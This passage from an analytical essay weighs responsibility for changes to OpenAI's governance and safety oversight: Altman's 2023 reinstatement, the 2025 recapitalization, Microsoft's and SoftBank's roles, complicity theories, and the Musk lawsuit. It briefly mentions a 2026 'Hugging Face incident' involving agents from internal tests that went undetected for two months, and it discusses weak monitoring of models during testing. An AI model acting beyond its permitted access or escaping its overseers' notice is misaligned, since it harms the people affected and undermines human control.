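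Some employees did know there was a problem. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a summary of a New York Times report about two employees who emailed top executives that the company was not adequately monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. If this account is right, OpenAI decided a safety question based on its release schedule. The mission-only rule appears to have been meant to prevent this, but it binds the PBC's directors and does not directly address its executives. The two employees spoke anonymously, so their account should be read with caution.

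OpenAI did slow down afterwards, which put it at some disadvantage. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the company announced in August that it was slowing development while it overhauled its training systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had restarted that run on 28 August under stricter security rules and had delayed the release of Astra, its first model with what it calls critical hacking ability. *Path to Astra* described these as the company's own decisions and did not mention the committee.

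The committee may have pressed for the pause in private, or executives may have decided on it themselves. Not for Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A few directors with other jobs and no researchers of their own are unlikely to catch what OpenAI's full-time engineers missed for two months.

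OpenAI's treatment of staff after the incident matters for the same reason. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported in October that OpenAI had fired safety employees involved in the investigation. Three of them responded in a public letter to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the committee needs to hear from people who do this work, and seeing colleagues fired may make others slower to speak up.

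The states' new powers have been easier to observe. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI about its safety incidents. California has also passed an AI safety law, SB 53, under which OpenAI can face penalties for breaking its own published safety rules. But in May 2026 OpenAI wrote a narrower set of rules for that purpose. Those rules apply largely to models it releases to the public, whereas the Hugging Face agents came from internal tests.

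### Was the old power worth more?

Critics of the backers can argue that the reversal of Altman's firing in November 2023 disabled the board's strongest power, the power to fire the CEO, and that every later safeguard depends on directors whom management finds acceptable. The first claim is well supported, since any future director who considers firing Altman will remember that most of the directors who did so in 2023 lost their seats.

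The state agreements do nothing to prevent this from happening again. None of their 20 terms covers a backer offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, and Microsoft is now in a better position to do so because its 2025 agreement with OpenAI lets it pursue AGI on its own. To replace Altman in late 2026, the Foundation would need the support of at least six of its 11 directors and would have to change the PBC's board. It would then face the same threat from employees and investors.

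The claim that later directors must suit management is only partly true. Altman and Microsoft may have influenced the choice of the first replacements, but the new board then appointed Kolter, who has delayed models, and Christiano, who publicly doubts that OpenAI is on course to be safe. If management controlled every appointment, it probably would not have chosen Christiano, although he was also appointed during a scandal and before a deadline set by the states.

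Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the old board had little usable power. They have a strong case about information, since in 2023 the directors had no procedure for finding out which safety reviews a model had passed. Their one sanction was also so drastic that employees threatened to resign en masse. A committee with the power to hold back one model for a few weeks can actually use it, because a short delay gives nobody a reason to resign.

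They add that the board fired Altman over his candour rather than a dispute about safety, so reversing the firing did not defeat any safety measure. This is the weakest part of their argument. Directors who meet occasionally can judge risks only from what others tell them, so their oversight of safety depends on the chief executive's honesty. The same is true of the present committee, because Kolter is entitled to everything the PBC's directors receive, but most of that comes from management. If a chief executive misled both groups, the committee's power over releases would be useless until someone else told it the truth, and the Foundation would then need the power of removal that failed in 2023.

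Oversight has therefore improved in the ordinary case, where executives are honest and a model needs more testing. It is weaker when the chief executive is the problem, as the 2023 directors believed he was. How much weaker depends on how likely the old board was to succeed in removing him. Altman would probably have returned even without Microsoft's offer, in which case the board lost a power that was already unreliable. State enforcement is a gain in both cases, because attorneys general don't depend on OpenAI's staff or investors to keep their jobs.

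### Who was responsible for each change

Few of these changes came from the backers alone.

| Change | Who decided | The backers' part |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the directors who fired Altman left | The directors, in negotiation with Altman | Microsoft's offer added to the pressure on them |
| The board lost most of its AI expertise in 2023 | The old directors and Altman, who agreed on the successors | Microsoft's executives suggested experienced managers and no safety specialists |
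| Altman returned to the board in 2024 | The new directors | Indirect, through his reinstatement |
| OpenAI closed safety teams | OpenAI's management | Indirect at most; Sutskever's departure weakened one team |
| The Safety and Security Committee gained power over releases | OpenAI's board | No evident part |
| The nonprofit's duty came to govern only safety decisions in the business | OpenAI, which proposed a new structure | Investors, including SoftBank, wanted ordinary shares |
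| The board lost its power to end Microsoft's access to future models by declaring AGI | OpenAI and Microsoft | Direct; Microsoft negotiated the change |
| The nonprofit kept control of appointments, and the states gained enforceable terms | The attorneys general, with OpenAI's agreement | SoftBank accepted the result |

Microsoft's clearest effects on oversight were on who sat on the board after the crisis and on the AGI clause. SoftBank's condition helped bring about a restructuring that reduced the nonprofit's authority, but SoftBank's published terms did not require that reduction, and OpenAI itself had proposed a larger one.

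The attorneys general could demand the best of the new safeguards because OpenAI needed their agreement to recapitalize, which it was doing largely to satisfy investors. Without the investors' demands, the states might never have written down any safety terms for OpenAI, and the nonprofit might have had more authority on paper but no one checking how it used it. Microsoft and SoftBank deserve little credit for this, since neither asked for those terms.

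## Dividing responsibility among those involved

Nobody could have reversed Altman's dismissal or recapitalized OpenAI alone. Microsoft's promise of jobs mattered in 2023 because employees were ready to leave, and their threat to leave mattered because the directors believed it. In 2025 SoftBank could make delay expensive, but only OpenAI's directors could adopt the new structure, and they needed Microsoft to approve it and two attorneys general not to object.

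When people cause harm together, their shares of the blame do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose two men roll a neighbour's car off a cliff, and either could have done it alone. Each is fully to blame for the loss, although the neighbour can claim the value of the car only once. If a third man had helped, each would have to pay less but would be no less to blame.

Complicity also requires a wrong to contribute to, and people disagree about whether there was one. The strongest candidate for 2023 is that Altman and his allies forced the nonprofit board to undo a decision within its powers before anyone had properly heard its reasons, and that he then helped choose the people who would supervise him. The strongest candidate for 2025 is that OpenAI's directors gave up the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps, and its power to end Microsoft's access to future models, without fully explaining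 why. Someone who thinks Altman's return rescued the company can use the same reasoning to assign credit.

### Joining in and making a difference

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that a person is accountable for what a group does if he intentionally does his part in it, even if his part makes no difference. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when more than a thousand Allied bombers attacked the city. It would have burned even if any one of them had not flown, so if people were accountable only for the difference they make, no crew member would be accountable for the destruction. On Kutz's view, even a bombardier who regrets the raid is accountable, because he intended to do his part in it.

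In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin discuss the refugee camps set up after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Aid agencies fed and treated people there, while the killers controlled many of the camps and used the supplies to regroup. The agencies did not share the killers' aims, but they knew where some of the aid was going. Lepora and Goodin hold that knowingly contributing to a wrong can be complicity even without a common purpose. The degree of complicity depends on how bad the wrong is, how much someone contributes, what they know, how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose, and how easily anyone could undo the contribution. Complicity can also be justified on balance, so a doctor might be right to stay in the camps.

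Altman is responsible for the campaign to reinstate him on both approaches, since he led it, knew its purpose and did more than anyone to bring it about. The approaches differ over people who played a small or indirect part. Kutz would hold each of the 745 employees who signed the letter accountable for forcing the directors out, because each signed in order to do that together. Rosie Campbell signed to keep her colleagues away from Microsoft, but she is accountable too on this view, because she meant to do so by making the board give in. Lepora and Goodin would assign an ordinary signatory very little responsibility, because one signature among 745 changed almost nothing and most signatories did not know why the board had acted.

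A very small share of responsibility is still more than none. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a hundred villagers at lunch, each bandit taking a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all of them go hungry. Under a theory that counted each bandit's contribution as zero, no one would be to blame for the hunger.

The two approaches also disagree about Microsoft in 2023. Nadella and Altman prepared a fallback together, coordinated their public statements and discussed the next board. On Kutz's view, this was a shared project to restore Altman or move his team to Microsoft, so Microsoft is accountable for his return even if he would have returned without its offer. On Lepora and Goodin's view, the answer depends partly on how much the offer mattered, and Altman would probably have returned without it. They would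 also consider whether each step could be undone. Microsoft could have withdrawn its promise of jobs at any time before the directors agreed to leave, but nobody could easily have reinstated them afterwards.

In SoftBank's case, Lepora and Goodin's account assigns more responsibility than Kutz's. Kutz would hold SoftBank accountable for replacing capped claims with shares, because it joined OpenAI in that project. The new AGI terms were not part of the project, so he would hold only OpenAI and Microsoft accountable for them. But SoftBank's deadline strengthened Microsoft's bargaining position on those terms, and SoftBank knew that Microsoft's consent was needed. Lepora and Goodin would count this as a contribution, though a slight one, since SoftBank gained nothing from it.

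Each theory has a gap in this case. Kutz can hold both Nadella and a junior engineer accountable, but he needs their different roles to explain why Nadella deserves a harsher response. Lepora and Goodin can grade how responsible each was, but only with causal estimates that nobody can make precisely. The degree of blame in the tables below is therefore based on contribution, knowledge and alternatives. The tables also include gain and special duties. Gain suggests a motive and affects what someone may owe afterwards, but it does not make an act wrong. A special duty, such as a director's, makes an act worse than it would be if a stranger did it.

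### What Microsoft knew

The best evidence about Microsoft's knowledge comes from Judge Gonzalez Rogers's ruling of 15 January 2026 on which of Musk's claims should go to trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Microsoft had asked her to dismiss the claim that it aided and abetted a breach of fiduciary duty by OpenAI, Altman and Brockman.

In California, someone is liable for aiding a breach of duty if they know that another person's conduct is a breach and give substantial assistance or encouragement. They need not share the other person's purpose, so the law is closer to Lepora and Goodin's account than to Kutz's. Microsoft disputed only whether it had known of a breach. A vague suspicion does not count as knowledge, but a jury may infer knowledge from the circumstances. The judge found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft's knowledge went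 beyond suspicion, and relied mainly on three documents.

Kevin Scott saw why a donor might feel cheated before Microsoft had invested anything in OpenAI. In a 2018 email, he wrote that he couldn't imagine OpenAI's donors had funded an open effort so that its members could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". He was reacting to Altman's plan for a business in AI training hardware, a year before OpenAI created its capped-profit company, and not to the deal Microsoft later signed.

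The notes of the October 2020 meeting are harder to interpret. Executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what the judge took to be OpenAI. Nadella said Microsoft needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai". Musk had publicly complained the month before that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, so the executives may have worried about publicity as much as about a breach of duty.

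The restructuring plan that Altman shared in February 2022 is the most relevant to what came later. One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". Because American law restricts how far a charity may serve private interests, a lawyer could honestly have recommended separating the nonprofit from the business. Still, Microsoft learned from the plan that Altman's commercial ambitions and the nonprofit's control were in tension. When the board dismissed him 21 months later, Nadella had reason to suspect that the dispute might be about control, even though D'Angelo told him almost nothing.

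Some evidence favored Microsoft. No deposition witness said that anyone had told the company about duties to Musk. In each of the three investment agreements, OpenAI represented that the deal would not breach an obligation to any third party, and OpenAI's application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk. The judge said this evidence contradicted Musk's account but did not eliminate the evidence supporting it.

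The judge held only that there was a factual dispute to try. At that stage a court must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the party resisting dismissal. The alleged breach concerned what OpenAI owed its donors, and Microsoft had allegedly assisted it by investing. She did not consider whether Microsoft wronged the board in November 2023, or whether anyone had weakened safety oversight. SoftBank was not a defendant. The ruling therefore supports only a finding that Microsoft understood what kind of organisation it was dealing with.

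Microsoft won on two other claims. Musk conceded that his contract interference claim could not proceed because he had dropped the contract claim on which it rested. The judge also rejected his unjust enrichment claim because Microsoft had received nothing directly from him. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes her as writing that Musk cited no evidence that Microsoft's retention of any benefit was unjust. In the full sentence, she made an exception for the evidence of aiding and abetting, which she was sending to trial, and she did not find that Microsoft's gains were fair.

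### The verdict and the appeal

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, whether Musk had sued in time. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the judge accepted their advisory verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

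Legislatures set filing deadlines because memories fade and people need to know when they are safe from a lawsuit. A lender who sues too late loses the right to collect, even though the borrower took the money. Microsoft was correspondingly modest in its statement, welcoming the decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

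The verdict was far removed in time from the conduct at issue here. OpenAI's defence was that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates for the three counts, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. The board fired Altman more than a year after the last of these dates, and SoftBank also invested after it.

The judge also kept the central moral question out of the trial. Law360 reported that she repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about AI safety and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said there might one day be a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". The jurors never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself acted badly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business. That argument is hard to reconcile with the defence of Microsoft's 2023 offer as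 ordinary recruitment, although Musk was a founder and donor, and for part of the time a director, which Microsoft never was.

Musk immediately announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The headline of The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) describes him as already appealing, but the article reports only that he intended to. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Musk might also have to wait, because the case had a second phase, with antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, and a party usually needs the judge's permission to appeal before the trial court has decided every claim. Even a successful appeal would settle only whether he had sued in time. Another jury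 would then have to consider what OpenAI owed its donors.

### Responsibility for the events of November 2023

SoftBank had no part in the 2023 reversal of Altman's firing, because it first invested in OpenAI in September 2024. It has since profited from the company that Altman returned to lead, but that does not mean it contributed to his return.

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Alternatives | Gain | Special duty |
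|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Very large: led the campaign and chose candidates for the board | High, including of Microsoft's plans | Good: a new company, or an inquiry before any return | Large: regained his post | High as a former director and chief executive |
| Microsoft | Large: gave staff somewhere to go and objected to candidates | High about the board's role, low about its reasons | Good: hire only those who had resigned, and give Shear time | Large: kept its partner and avoided a $25 billion hiring bill | Moderate: it had invested on terms that put the mission first |
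| The four directors who dismissed Altman | Large: explained too little and had no firm successor | High about Altman, low about how staff would react | Good before the firing, poor by Monday | None evident, except that Sutskever held valuable shares | Very high |
| Employees | Very large together, tiny one by one | Low for most, high for a few executives | Fair: ask for evidence before threatening to leave | Large for those selling shares | Low for most, higher for executives |
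| Thrive and other investors | Moderate: put the share sale at risk | Low about the board's reasons | Good: postpone the sale without tying it to Altman | Large if the company recovered | Low |

Altman bears the most responsibility for the pressure on the board. He knew what the directors had complained about and was the person they accused, so he had the strongest reason to stay out of choosing their successors. Law360 also reported evidence that he held stakes worth over $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which have since signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. It would be unfair to infer that he fought for his job because of these stakes, but they are a reason someone independent should have chosen his overseers.

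Microsoft bears substantial responsibility, though not equally for each act. It did nothing wrong by preparing a subsidiary. It deserves moderate criticism for its assurance that it had room for everyone, because Nadella gave it without knowing the board's reasons, though he had asked for them and feared losing the researchers. It deserves the most criticism for objecting to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon. Urgency does not excuse those objections, because Nadella was discussing governance that would last for years.

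The directors are an odd case in the table, because the wrong was an attack on their own office. Sutskever signed the employee letter, so Kutz would count him as a participant in the campaign, although he had helped to start the crisis and signed out of fear for the company. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo never joined the campaign, but all four directors made it much easier by firing Altman without a case they were willing to show anyone. Their duty to the mission included ensuring that the decision held, and they failed to do so because they prepared poorly. In their favour, they secured an inquiry before three of them left the board.

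Most employees had heard no evidence against Altman, and their company seemed to be collapsing. Mira Murati did have evidence against him. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, she testified that Altman had deceived senior leaders and was "creating chaos", but that she wanted him to stay as chief executive because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Supporting him was a defensible choice between two bad outcomes. Keeping her evidence from the colleagues who signed the letter after her was harder to defend, since they might have chosen differently if they had known.

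Thrive could reasonably refuse to buy shares at the agreed price from a company in turmoil. It is more to blame for tying the sale to one person's return.

### Responsibility for the changes of 2025

| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Alternatives | Gain | Special duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's new board | Very large: made the decision | High | Fair: keep the caps and raise less money | None evident for most directors | Very high |
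| Altman | Large: proposed and negotiated the change | High | Fair | Indirect, through companies that sell to OpenAI | High |
| Microsoft | Large: could have blocked the change, and renegotiated the AGI clause | High | Good: accept the panel and still agree to lose access after AGI | Very large | Moderate |
| SoftBank | Moderate: made delay cost $12.5 billion to $20 billion | High about the caps, unclear about the mission | Good: state publicly that regulators could take longer | Large | Low |
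| Other investors | Moderate: had already asked for a change in 2024 | High about the caps | Good: accept capped returns or invest elsewhere | Large | Low |
| Attorneys general | Moderate: could have sued to stop it, and chose not to | High about the terms | Good: object, or insist on more time | No financial gain | Very high |
| Employees | Small | Mixed | Fair: some former staff publicly objected | Large for those holding shares | Low |

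OpenAI's directors carry the main responsibility for what happened in 2025, because they had months to deliberate and were the only people in the negotiations whose first duty was to the mission. They deserve credit for keeping the nonprofit in control after hearing objections. But they never fully explained why the charity should give up the largest profits, and no one outside OpenAI could have explained it for them.

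Microsoft gained a great deal. *Microsoft in the Crosshairs as the Musk-Altman Courtroom Battle Gets Underway* (Phillips, 2026) still valued its stake at about $135 billion in April 2026, based on OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. By the verdict OpenAI was worth around $852 billion, which would make a 27% stake worth about $230 billion, although later share sales have probably reduced Microsoft's percentage. Nadella told the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). This is a good answer to the objection that Microsoft's profit was wrong in itself, but not to objections about the AGI clause, because Microsoft had accepted the original clause as part of the risk and was paid for taking it.

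So Microsoft's responsibility in 2025 is narrow but serious. It concerns the AGI clause, which protected people with less influence over the talks than Microsoft had, not the bargain over Microsoft's capped claims.

SoftBank's responsibility is smaller, because it asked openly for a change OpenAI already planned. Its only obligation to the mission was the one any investor has to a charity, not to invite the directors to betray their duty. Its fault was the pressure its deadline put on the regulators, which it could have eased with one sentence in its release.

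The attorneys general did not share the investors' aims, so Kutz would not count them among those responsible. Lepora and Goodin would, because officials contribute to the result when they allow a transaction that they have the power and duty to challenge. The attorneys general deserve substantial credit for the 20 concessions, but they remain answerable for what they accepted, including rules that give the states notice of important changes but no veto.

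### Five excuses

The excuse that someone else would have done it is strongest for hiring Altman. Several companies wanted him and his colleagues, and he could have founded his own, so Microsoft may not have made the board's position much worse by employing him. Lepora and Goodin would therefore reduce its share of responsibility. Kutz would not, because he ignores the difference one participant makes. The excuse is weaker for Microsoft's other actions, because no other company had licences to OpenAI's technology and enough spare computing to take in the whole staff at once, and no other company was advising Altman on directors. In 2025 the excuse helps SoftBank, because other investors had already demanded a new structure, but it does not help Microsoft, because nobody else held the approval right.

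Microsoft had no vote on the board, as its executives have often pointed out, so it had no director's duty to break. It may still have misused the power it did have. The employees had no votes either, yet they did more than anyone to overturn the board's decision. Lacking a vote can even count against an outsider who helps choose directors, because the rules had deliberately left that choice to someone else.

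The strength of the excuse "they asked us" depends on who was asking. Altman began the discussion of board candidates on 21 November 2023, so Microsoft did not force its views on him. But the board had dismissed him four days earlier, and he had no authority to invite a commercial partner to vet its successors. He was like an accountant under investigation asking his biggest client to help choose the next auditor. In 2025 the request came from OpenAI's directors, who did have authority, so the excuse is much better, and SoftBank cannot be said to have imposed an outside plan on an unwilling charity. A backer still has to consider whether the directors' request involves giving up something they ought to keep, and OpenAI's contractual assurances did not persuade Judge Gonzalez Rogers that Microsoft could stop considering that question.

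The 2023 directors failed first, in that their handling of the firing created the crisis. Microsoft can fairly say that it was reacting to other people's mistakes and that, with customers to protect, it could not wait indefinitely for an explanation. This justified preparing for a collapse and pressing the directors hard for their reasons. It would also justify publicly calling for them to resign, but not imposing a commercial test on their replacements, because the directors' mishandling of one decision did not give Microsoft the power to choose the next board.

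No authority approved what Microsoft did in 2023. Britain's competition regulator decided only whether Microsoft had gained enough control over OpenAI for merger law to apply. In 2025 the attorneys general examined the recapitalization for months and did not object, which answers most of the complaint that the parties acted secretly or bypassed the public's representatives. But a decision not to sue is a judgment about what the law requires and what a state can win in court, so a company can satisfy its regulators and still have asked for more than it should.

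### If the offer made no difference, or oversight did not weaken

These judgments depend on how far Microsoft's offer changed the outcome and how much oversight suffered, and the evidence on both is mixed. The table shows how the judgments would change if either the offer had made no difference or oversight had not suffered.

| Judgment | If Microsoft's offer made no difference | If oversight did not weaken |
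|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's promise of jobs for all staff | Milder for Lepora and Goodin, unchanged for Kutz | Milder: the board still lost a decision that was its to make |
| Microsoft's objections to board candidates | Unchanged | Same conflict of interest, less harm |
| The employees' letter and Thrive's suspended sale | Somewhat heavier, since they were then enough to move the board | Milder |
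| SoftBank's funding condition | Unchanged | Reduced to the lost claim on extreme profits |
| Microsoft's new AGI terms | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged, since the board lost this particular power anyway |
| The 2023 directors' mistakes | Heavier | Milder |

If Microsoft's offer made no difference, the company is not to blame for the outcome, but it is still responsible for making the offer. Nadella could not have known on Sunday night whether the offer would be decisive, so the criticism that he acted before learning the directors' reasons applies in either case.

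The assumption about oversight holds when executives are honest but not when the chief executive is the problem. Anyone who thinks it far more likely that the executives were honest should judge the backers more leniently for the consequences, especially SoftBank, whose condition helped bring about a transaction that gave the states their new powers. They can still object that Microsoft helped choose the directors who would investigate Altman, because nobody, including Nadella, knew that week whether Altman had been honest.
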